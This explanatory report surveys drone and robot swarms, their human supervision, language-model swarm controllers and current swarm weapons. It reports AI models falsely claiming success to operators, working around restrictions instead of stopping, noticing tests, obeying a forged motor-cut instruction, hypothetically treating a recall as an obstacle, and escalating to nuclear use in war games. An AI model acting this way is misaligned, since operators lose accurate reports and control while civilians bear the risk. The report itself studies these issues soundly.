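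Kouvaros and colleagues proved that two agents could both survive two steps but not three, and that with three or more agents, at least two could survive up to five steps. They showed only that this survival was possible, and the check for guaranteed survival failed after a single step. Some six-step calculations reached the one-hour time limit. Large AI models contain billions of adjustable numbers, so a comparable proof about a general AI directing a swarm is a very long way off.

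In these experiments, the network stayed fixed after training. A swarm that kept learning in the field could move away from the behaviour its designers had checked. AERoS does not cover such learning by individual robots, but it suggests combining AERoS with an existing assurance process for machine learning.

An opponent can make a rare failure common. In the example above, the shared condition that makes all 10,000 machines err occurs once in 1,000 missions. If an opponent discovers that condition and can reproduce it, it may occur in every mission. An opponent who jams sensors or shoots machines down also adds noise and reduces density, the two changes that destroy order in the Vicsek model. Chazelle's flocking theorem still holds under some hostile disturbance, but only if the disturbance fades over time, and an opponent has no reason to let it fade.

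The theorems leave out much of what makes a weapon dangerous. Vicsek's particles have no mass, and Chazelle's model of flocking birds omits battery limits, wind and message delays. Neither model includes targets or bystanders, so a proof that all the machines will fly in the same direction does not show whether they can tell a soldier from a farmer. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. Judging a swarm by that standard depends more on predicting its effects on people than on predicting its formation.

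Most of the proofs also assume that the machines' rules stay the same. A directing AI might change the swarm's goal or formation several times in one operation, and a guarantee about the old rules would not automatically cover the new ones. Engineers could limit the AI to orders they had already checked, which would make the swarm more predictable but give up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a general AI.

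Physical limits still hold when a swarm's rules change. An insect-sized flier with a four-minute battery cannot get far, whatever its neighbours do or the AI directing it orders. Designers can add similar limits, such as a timer that permanently disables a weapon. These limits restrict where and for how long a swarm can do harm, but the safety of people within its range would still depend on how it behaves.

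## Experiments with robot swarms and their operators

In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (2014), Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal reported that 1,024 robots called Kilobots had arranged themselves on a table into shapes such as a star and the letter K. Each robot was about 3 cm wide, shuffled on vibrating legs and could exchange messages only with robots within a few body widths. All of them carried the same program and the same picture of the target shape. Four stationary robots marked where the shape should start. The others moved around the edge of the group and stopped when their neighbours' messages showed that they had reached a free place inside the shape. The process took about 12 hours.

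Outdoor experiments have used far fewer machines. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, flew 30 drones as a flock with no central computer. They first tuned the flocking rules in simulations that included delays and sensor errors. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, flew 100 drones inside a circle 250 metres wide, where each drone had to avoid the others while crossing on its own route. They also simulated up to 5,000 drones.

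These numbers are large for outdoor research, where few teams have flown more than a few dozen drones at once. But the drones relied on messages from one another, and nobody jammed those messages or sent false ones.

### Robots that mislead the others

In many swarms, robots agree on a direction by averaging their headings with their neighbours', as the particles in Vicsek's model do. Averaging evens out random errors but doesn't protect the swarm from a robot that never changes its heading because it is faulty or controlled by an enemy.

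Suppose 40 robots can all sense one another, and one keeps to a fixed heading 40 degrees to the left of the others' initial heading. In each round of averaging, the other 39, all working correctly, close one-fortieth of the gap between their heading and that robot's. With a round every two seconds, the one robot turns the rest of the swarm halfway towards its own heading in about 55 seconds and nine-tenths of the way in about three minutes.

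Larger swarms can be less reliable than smaller ones. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On fault tolerance and scalability of swarm robotic systems*, deliberately caused failures in robots that had to travel together towards a beacon. The worst failures were again those in which robots stopped moving but kept signalling. With these failures, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew, because a larger swarm is likely to contain more robots that have failed in this way.

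*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a method for limiting the influence of robots that submit false data. "Byzantine" is the engineering term for a member that behaves wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Robots paid digital tokens to submit a measurement and earned tokens when it agreed with the others' measurements. Those that kept submitting false values ran out of tokens and lost their influence. The method worked with up to 24 physical robots. However, it treats agreement as a sign that a measurement is correct, so it would not catch a common-mode failure. If most of the robots had the same faulty sensor, the healthy ones would run out of tokens.

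### Commanding a group

Nobody can fly 100 drones at once the way a pilot flies one, by watching its camera feed, steering with a stick, seeing the response within a fraction of a second and correcting any drift.

DARPA's OFFSET programme tried an alternative. It aimed to let small infantry units command large groups of air and ground robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system built by a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. Software summarised the situation for the commander by grouping the vehicles by task and displaying only the discoveries it ranked as most relevant.

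The commander then gave an order for a whole task, such as inspecting a building. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these orders to the plays that a quarterback calls in American football. Control was only partly decentralised, because each vehicle planned its own route but a central program usually chose the vehicles.

Reports of the results reached the commander late and with gaps. Some vehicles lost contact when buildings blocked their line of sight to the base station. Others got stuck in traffic near the launch area and had to find a new route or wait for the commander to intervene. If a vehicle's icon didn't move, the commander could not tell at a glance whether the vehicle had missed the order, was blocked or had lost contact.

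### Waiting for the swarm to settle

An operator who gets no immediate response may send another order, which can make things worse. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together. After each order to change direction, the robots at first headed slightly different ways and needed several rounds of averaging to agree.

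Each person tried the task without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Targets found | Direction orders given | Connectedness of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

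The last column measures how well the robots were linked to their neighbours. With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues call this effect "neglect benevolence", meaning that a swarm can benefit when its operator leaves it alone for a while. The people still found fewer targets with the delay, so the better cohesion did not make up for the late information. The predictive display recovered most of the loss.

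Waiting before changing a swarm's goal can also get it to the new goal sooner. For example, a robot heading for a goal 10 metres away might cover a tenth of the remaining distance per second, slowing as it approaches. If the operator changes the goal to 5 metres at the start, the robot slows down early and takes 46 seconds to get within 5 cm of it. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the robot is already that close when the new order arrives.

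*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that this effect exists for a class of swarms with simple, linear rules, and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and can do better when the display shows how far the robots are from agreement.

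This advice is hard to follow in an emergency, because an operator who sees a swarm heading towards civilians will not want to wait for it to settle. An order to stop is simpler than an order to turn back, because each machine can obey it without agreeing on a direction with the others. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the robots stopped by switching off their motors. That works for ground robots, but a drone that does the same will fall on whatever is below.

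### One commander and a hundred vehicles

OFFSET's final exercise took place in November 2021 at an army training town at Fort Campbell. It involved more than 300 vehicles from two teams, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the Raytheon-led team's two commanders over 12 shifts, using a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

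| Period | Estimates | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, high winds and network failures | 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, final shift with two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0% |
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% |

Adams and colleagues give the overall share as 3.19%, but they divided the 377 overload estimates by the number of normal estimates, not the total. Either way, overload was uncommon and brief. They conclude that one person can supervise 100 mixed robots. At that ratio, a swarm of 10,000 would need 100 commanders, far fewer than the 500 to 2,000 implied by the limits in AERoS.

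The evidence for such a ratio is thin. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and they practised with it for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the team could not measure visual workload, probably one of the largest demands on the commander. The team instead used values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on the meter's good readings.

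The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November the commander had 91 real vehicles available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The number of different vehicles used that day reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The commander also relied on other people to change batteries, watch for safety problems and pass on messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the second OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles. These included a swarm commander who followed the overall situation, an operator who turned the plan into orders, and a "health engineer" who watched the network and individual machines.

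Printed tags stood in for the commanders' opponents, and some had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a robot. The transmitters disabled so many drones that the organisers added a mobile "medic", a person who walked through the launch area and revived drones with a handheld device. In a war, destroyed drones could not be revived, and the enemy might also attack the commander.

Even so, the exercise showed how control can fail. The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, when the network kept failing while the commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 45 km/h, and some began to fall almost at once. The commander was receiving no position data and could not issue orders until it returned. The attempt to recall the drones began about six minutes after launch.

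The other commander said "We were flying blind" about a separate occasion when the data was at least half a minute old. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels 300 metres in half a minute.

Workload also depended on whether the commanders could trust the software. They could work quickly when they let the system choose vehicles, but it sometimes mixed real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have injured people in the launch area. The commander then had to pick vehicles one by one and felt "red lined". A person can supervise many machines mainly because software makes most of the choices, so they can supervise far fewer when they have to check those choices.

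### Changing numbers and too much intervention

A swarm's size can change during a mission as machines fail, return for batteries or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect people's workload. In two online studies with 34 participants in total, each person watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7.

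Compared with when the swarm stayed the same size, people tended to rate the workload the same or higher after it shrank by two drones, and the same or lower after it grew by two. These differences disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, but large increases made people less accurate. Hunt and colleagues had expected larger changes to affect workload more. They suggest that people start afresh mentally after a big change. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the paper reports averages and standard errors without significance tests.

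Hunt and colleagues recommend that designers increase swarm size gradually and perhaps use a large change to clear lingering workload. A commander in combat would often be unable to follow this advice, because enemy action would partly determine when the swarm shrinks.

More robots do not always improve performance. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), online players steered simulated robots to push an object through a maze, and the results suggested that the task had an optimal number of robots.

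Human intervention has a similar optimum. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) found that a simulated swarm needed some human guidance in places with many obstacles and narrow passages, but performed worse with too much. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its underground robots to work with very little human help. In the field, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, so the team gave the supervisor a larger role. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

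### What makes a person's control real

A human commander was on duty throughout the shift in which the drones fell, but could not order them back for several minutes. This fits the central claim of *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of research on human-swarm teams in disaster response. Longo argues that control depends on certain conditions and that a person's presence is not enough. Operators must be able to see what matters, know how uncertain it is, and challenge or override the system, and the organisation must review their decisions fairly afterwards. Otherwise, the person nearest the machines may take the blame for a failure that designers and managers caused.

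Longo allows people to set a mission's purpose and limits and leave navigation to the drones. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish control through advance planning from control in real time. Planning ahead gives people more time to think about moral choices, but less information about what will happen, than real-time control does. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to adjust the plan later. One OFFSET commander said that the system had no real way to amend a mission plan once new threats appeared, though the commander could still send vehicles separate orders.

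Some designers want the swarm to take over tasks when sensors indicate that its operator is overloaded. This could help for a few minutes, but Longo warns that operators may not understand why control has shifted and may lose practice at difficult decisions. The sensors can also be wrong. At Fort Campbell, stress appears to have raised a commander's estimated physical effort even though the commander was barely exerting any. Under enemy fire, a similar system could take control from a frightened operator who was coping well.

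## Experiments with general AI as the controller of a swarm

The commanders at Fort Campbell ordered whole tasks and left the flying to software. Researchers have since put a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the commander's place. Three studies from 2026 did this in simulation, with 3 to 30 machines.

### A slow planner above fast controllers

In the usual design, a person speaks or types a goal in ordinary words and the model turns it into tasks or positions. Conventional software then flies each machine and keeps it from hitting the others. The work is split this way because a quadcopter corrects its balance hundreds of times a second, while a large model may need many seconds to answer. The Pentagon has held a contest for "orchestrator" software of roughly this design.

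In *SkySim*, Shibu, Saleh and colleagues (2026) tested this design with 3, 10 and 30 simulated quadcopters. The model, which they name as Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, received every drone's position and a command such as "Form a circle". It had to reply with only a list of target coordinates. A separate program steered the drones to those points, checked their spacing 20 times a second and pushed apart any two that came within 0.8 metres of each other.

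The model gave correct positions for all the set shapes, which included a grid, a sphere and a Christmas tree. Shibu and colleagues also tried to cause crashes by sending ten drones to a single point and by making ten drones swap places through the centre. None collided because the spacing program kept them apart, and it would have worked the same way whether the model or a person had chosen the points.

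Planning took about 34 seconds for 3 drones and 50 seconds for 30, and sometimes more than 100 seconds. The increase was modest for ten times as many drones, but the model has to read and write a position for each one, so 10,000 drones would require 30,000 numbers of input and another 30,000 of output. The shapes were also stationary, and the simulator supplied perfect position data. One central computer assigned every position, which made the swarm more like a drone light show than a flock of starlings.

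### Ten drones and four missions

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), the model was involved throughout the mission. It read the drones' state, sent a command through a fixed set of software tools, checked the result and chose the next step. A supervising program sent it a reminder if, for example, it tried to finish while drones were still in the air.

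Six models each attempted four missions ten times with ten simulated drones. In the first, the drones had to spread out over a 400 by 300 metre rectangle, with a planning tool that calculated good positions. The second was the same task without the tool. The third was a star formation, in which the team sent drones to distant places so that their paths would cross. In the fourth, drones had to fly close enough to four ground sensors to read them, and the model had to switch on irrigation only if the average humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was 30 °C or higher.

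| Model | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without it (easier test) | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sixth model, the much smaller Qwen3 8B, formed the star twice and achieved little else.

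GPT 5.2 scored higher without the planning tool because the standard for success was lower. With the tool, every drone had to reach its place, land and switch off its motors, and GPT 5.2 often left out the last steps. Without the tool, a run counted as a success if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and none collided. The percentages are also rough because there were few runs. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

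The irrigation results are the most worrying for weapons. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. Irrigation was needed in about half the runs, so guessing at random would have worked about as well. The models usually had the facts and a one-line rule, and still acted wrongly. GPT 5.2 tended to switch the water on when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended to leave it off when it was needed. In a weapon, GPT 5.2's kind of mistake would mean attacking when the conditions for an attack had not been met.

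### Newer models, one drone at a time

Those six models are all older than GPT-6 Astra. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested several newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but each model controlled only one drone. On six ordinary tasks, such as flying a square, eight of eleven models succeeded in at least 90% of their simulated trials with one common autopilot, and seven did with another.

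The models were much less reliable at reporting what had happened. Of 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed, and in 62 of those the model told its operator that it had succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke count 30 of the 62 false reports as their own fault, because the model was repeating a false message from the control software. One model said in the same message that its mission was complete and that the drone was 1,209 metres from its launch point. The most common failure, in 20 trials, was sending the next command before the drone had arrived, and the models reported all 20 as successes.

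The language models also kept time badly. When told to hover for about ten seconds, they hovered for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 24% of the flights came within two seconds of the target. The models had no clock and no command for waiting, so they could let time pass only by requesting more data. Three of nine models succeeded on a long survey flight. By contrast, a drone with no language model involved finished a 38-minute survey even though its controlling program was disconnected for four minutes, because the server and the autopilot kept track of the mission.

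Conventional software can therefore make up for some of a model's weaknesses and also enforce limits. Ramos Silva and Burke ordered models to fly a simulated drone 50 kilometres, far beyond a boundary set in the server. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. They tried in the other 62, and the server blocked every attempt.

The same system also flew real drones. Models from five companies were each tested on two aircraft, and had to pick a random direction, fly one metre that way and land. All ten combinations eventually succeeded, but this took 20 attempts in total.

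### A model in every robot

A language model can also be part of each robot's decision loop, which is closer to decentralised control. In *LLM-Foraging*, Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4 to 10 simulated wheeled robots its own connection to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The robots searched an arena for objects and carried them to a central zone.

Existing software handled the driving and searching. A robot consulted its model only after delivering an object, returning empty-handed, or searching for a minute without success. The model picked from a short list of actions, such as going back to the last good spot or following a trail another robot had recorded. The models exchanged no messages and influenced one another only through the shared record of trails, which a central server kept.

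Li and colleagues compared this with a conventional program in 36 set-ups, with ten 20-minute trials of each. The robots with language models collected more objects in 33 set-ups, and 70% more on average. The advantage was 142% when the objects lay in clusters but only 19% when they were scattered at random, which left little for the model to work out.

The language model had two advantages in the comparison. The team had tuned the conventional program for only one of the 36 set-ups, because tuning it for all of them would have taken about 21,600 hours of simulation. The language model could also send a robot back to its last good spot after a failed search, which the conventional program could not do. Some of the gain may come from that option rather than from better judgement.

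The model took 6.6 seconds on average to answer. That was tolerable because each robot queried it only about once a minute, but Li and colleagues expect the delay to become a serious constraint on real hardware or with more frequent decisions. The robots no longer depend on one central commander, but they all depend on the same model, so the swarm is still open to common-mode failure.

None of the three swarm studies included an enemy, jamming or people on the ground. The studies can show that a model fails at an easy task, but a model's success in them is weak evidence of how it would control weapons in a war.

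### Delay, errors and missing proofs

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) is a survey of when a language model can join a control system without making it unstable. Du and Chan recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits, while a faster controller with proven behaviour moves the machines. Most of the model's faults then resemble problems engineers already know from controlling machines over unreliable networks.

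| Fault in the model | Familiar network problem | What it could do to a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The order fits a situation that has changed |
| No answer | Lost message | The machines keep following the previous order |
| Answer in a limited set of words or numbers | Rounding | Directions come in coarse steps |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Disturbance | The machines carry out the wrong order |

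Delay matters more as machines get faster. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels 66 metres in the 6.6 seconds that GPT-5-mini needed and 500 metres in the 50 seconds that SkySim took to plan. A lost answer may be harmless if the drone's previous order was to hover, but not if that order was to attack anything that entered an area.

For wrong answers, Du and Chan outline how a proof of stability might work. Suppose the model's setting differs from the ideal one by an error δ, and that changing the setting by one unit changes a machine's steering command by at most L units. The change in the command, Δu, then has a limit:

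|Δu| ≤ L|δ|

If the fast controller can cope with disturbances of that size, the machines will stay close to their intended behaviour. The argument depends on knowing how large δ can be, which nobody knows for language models, because a model can be just as confident when it is wrong. Du and Chan therefore call this a template rather than a theorem, and they found almost no published proofs of stability for systems with a language model in the loop.

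Even a controller with a complete proof of stability will fly the drones to the wrong building if the model gives it the wrong target.

A directing AI could also destabilise a swarm by changing which machines listen to which. In the standard mathematical model of robots that average with their neighbours, the connections between robots determine how fast they all agree. If 30 robots that all listen to one another switch to a ring, in which each listens only to the two beside it, the slowest part of reaching agreement takes nearly 700 times as long. The AI might reasonably propose the ring to save radio capacity. Cutting two links in the ring would split the swarm into two groups that might never agree.

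### Judgement in simulated crises

An AI directing a swarm would also have to decide when to use force, which none of the drone experiments tested. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer by having language models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

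Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. The rate of actual nuclear use was lower but still high.

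| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. The game offered eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any.

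GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. In games without a deadline, it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons (17%) and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

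The models' announcements were also a poor guide to their actions. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once the crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. An officer who relied on the stated plans of an AI directing a swarm could be misled in the same way, even if the AI had followed its stated plans in every minor operation.

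There are good reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts. There were only 21 games, and each percentage in the table appears to be based on just 14 appearances by a model. The countries were fictional, and one side's leader was described as tolerant of risk, so a model may have been playing a character. Every game had a winner, which gave the models a reason to avoid concessions. No lives were at stake, and a model may well have treated the exercise as a game.

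In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios involving real countries, and repeated every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of answers.

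These rates are lower than Payne's probably only in part because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about 26% of games, well below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. Playing against an opponent that also escalates probably pushed the models much further than single questions do. The two studies also used mostly different models.

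The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent, with all five repetitions agreeing for only 43% of the escalation questions. Some variation is normal, because the team shuffled the answer options and used a setting that allows replies to vary. Still, a commander who asked the same question twice might get different advice. Three of the models also chose nuclear options more often when extra sentences mentioned a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

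### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These incidents involved no weapons and no orders to use force, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI directing a swarm would ignore its limits. But they make it harder to assume that such an AI would stop at every obstacle. It would face a similar choice if a drone met a no-fly zone on the way to its target. The safest arrangement is probably a boundary enforced by separate software, like the one that blocked all 62 attempts in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials.

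Testing a directing AI before giving it weapons may also become less informative. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. A model that can tell a test from a real mission might behave better or worse in the mission than it did in the test. Ramos Silva and Burke saw a small example of this when they told Claude Haiku 4.5 that its drone was real, not simulated, and it added a safety check before take-off that it had previously left out. The change was an improvement, but the simulation had not shown what the model would do with a real aircraft.

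### Whether a more capable AI is more predictable

A better model should carry out clear orders more predictably. It is less likely to forget to land the drones or to misapply a one-line rule. Careful reasoning can also help it recognise an order it should refuse. Ramos Silva and Burke sent models a forged message that included an instruction to cut a drone's motors. Grok 4.20 obeyed in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and refused in all ten with it on, though this difference comes from only one model.

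It may be harder to predict how a more capable model will carry out an order. Suppose a commander tells a swarm to keep a bridge under observation until noon. A weak model might send the drones to the bridge and let their batteries run out. A stronger one could rotate them, borrow drones from another unit, or move some into an area the commander had meant to avoid but had not mentioned. It might even treat a recall as an obstacle to finishing the task. Each extra ability makes success more likely but also increases the number of possible plans the commander has to foresee.

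Designers can limit this by offering the model a short list of actions, as Li and colleagues did. In 53,189 requests, their robots fell back on the conventional program only three times because an answer was late or unusable. But even a short list allows many sequences of actions. With three options at each of 20 decisions, a single robot has about 3.5 billion. The list rules out forbidden actions, but designers can't predict from it how the model will combine the permitted ones.

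Better average performance also makes the remaining failures harder to find, because testers need many more trials to see a rare one. A commander who has watched hundreds of missions go well will probably check the AI's orders less carefully.

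## Swarm weapons in use and on order

Armies already launch drones by the hundred, but the largest groups that reliable reports describe coordinating in combat have about eight members. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288* reported that Russia sent 502 attack and decoy drones against Ukraine on one night in September 2025. That raid was not a swarm, but the same bulletin quoted a Wall Street Journal article about Ukraine's new drone swarms, which usually consisted of three drones.

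The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar made the same distinction in Israel Ayer y Hoy's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021). He said the attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facility with several drones and cruise missiles was not a swarm attack. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, describes most current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", meaning that software lets one person direct several machines. It calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones, only "swarm-like".

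Simple coordination between weapons is not new. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and in a salvo the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Armies now want drones that adapt to one another, because these should waste fewer attacks. In a 2018 US military simulation, 800 coordinated drones destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 independent ones.

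| System | Group size | What the machines do themselves | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli drones, Gaza, 2021 | Small, exact number unpublished | Coordinate a search | Which targets to attack |
| Pasika, Ukraine | Unpublished | Fly to an area and wait there together | The targets and when to strike |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 in combat, 25 in tests | Choose which drone strikes first, and when | The target zone and the order to engage |
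| V2U, Russia | 2 to about 6, once 7 | Take turns and probably select targets | Disputed |
| LUCAS with planned software, US | Unannounced | Navigate and manoeuvre together | Whether to strike |
| British Army trials, 2026 | 8 | Share out searching and tracking | Whether to make a simulated strike |

### Gaza, 2021

An Israeli paratroop company flew small swarms of quadcopters over southern Gaza in May 2021, with each drone watching its own patch of land. When the army detected a rocket launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the site. The company's commander said the swarms had flown more than 30 sorties and helped other drones carry out attacks.

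Defense Update reports that the swarms made some of the strikes themselves, but that people at the company's command post assessed the targets first. Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) found no indication that the swarm decided whom to kill.

Many writers' claim that this was the first true swarm in combat is hard to check. The Straits Times reports that it is unclear how the drones communicated, and Modern War Institute notes how little anyone knows about the event. A planner could have assigned each drone an area of land before take-off, leaving them little to decide together.

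### Ukraine's small teams

Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, takes over most of the flying. The drones fly themselves to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that the system was highly effective against massed Russian assaults, but gave no figures.

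Swarmer's software leaves more decisions to the drones. In a typical attack on a trench, the operator gives one scout and two bombers an area to search and orders an attack when they find an enemy position. The scout maps a route, and the bombers work out which of them will attack and when. If one drone runs low on battery, the others adjust.

A Ukrainian officer said such a mission takes three people instead of nine. That is still one person per drone, far more than at Fort Campbell.

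Communication is one obstacle to larger groups. The officer said Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. If every drone sends updates to every other, 3 drones need 6 streams of messages, 25 need 600 and 100 need 9,900. Sending updates only to neighbouring drones would cut this traffic but slow coordination.

Writers disagree about how common these swarms are. Kryzhanivska found in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2025) that some outlets described Swarmer's system as still in testing and others as in regular use. RUSI wrote in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. These accounts can be reconciled, because swarms can be routine for one unit and still be a tiny part of the war. The officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, so roughly 300 drones took part, while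 Ukraine was making drones by the million.

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies struggled to get drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and concentrated on fibre-optic drones instead. A pilot steers these through a long cable that jammers can't block. Because each drone needs its own pilot, this shift took both sides away from swarms, at least in those months.

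### Russia's V2U

The V2U is probably the closest thing in use to a swarm that selects its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025. By mid-May the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that Russia was flying 30 to 50 a day.

The wing colours that set the order of attack also help the drones recognise one another and stay in formation, even when jamming blocks their radios. The Straits Times describes a risk that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead will attack out of turn, but does not report how often this happens.

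It is also unclear whether a person can take control of the V2U after launch. Ukrainian military intelligence found a mobile-network connection through which an operator could fly the drone by hand. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, citing Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones that lacked the parts for operator control. Both findings could be correct, because Russia has changed the design over time.

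In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests the software may have failed to distinguish civilians from soldiers, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. An operator could also have chosen the target if the drones had a working link.

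Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains why the software might fail here. Tanks and howitzers are distinctive, but a civilian car carrying soldiers looks like any other car unless the drone sees people in uniform get in. If the software misidentified the target, using seven drones did not protect the people in the market, because all seven probably ran the same software. CSIS reports that Russia has continued to use and modify the V2U despite civilian casualties.

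### American orders

The United States used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone based on Iran's Shahed-136, in combat before it chose swarming software for the drone. Each one costs about $35,000. According to 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine* (2026), US forces fired a large number of them in the first salvos of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

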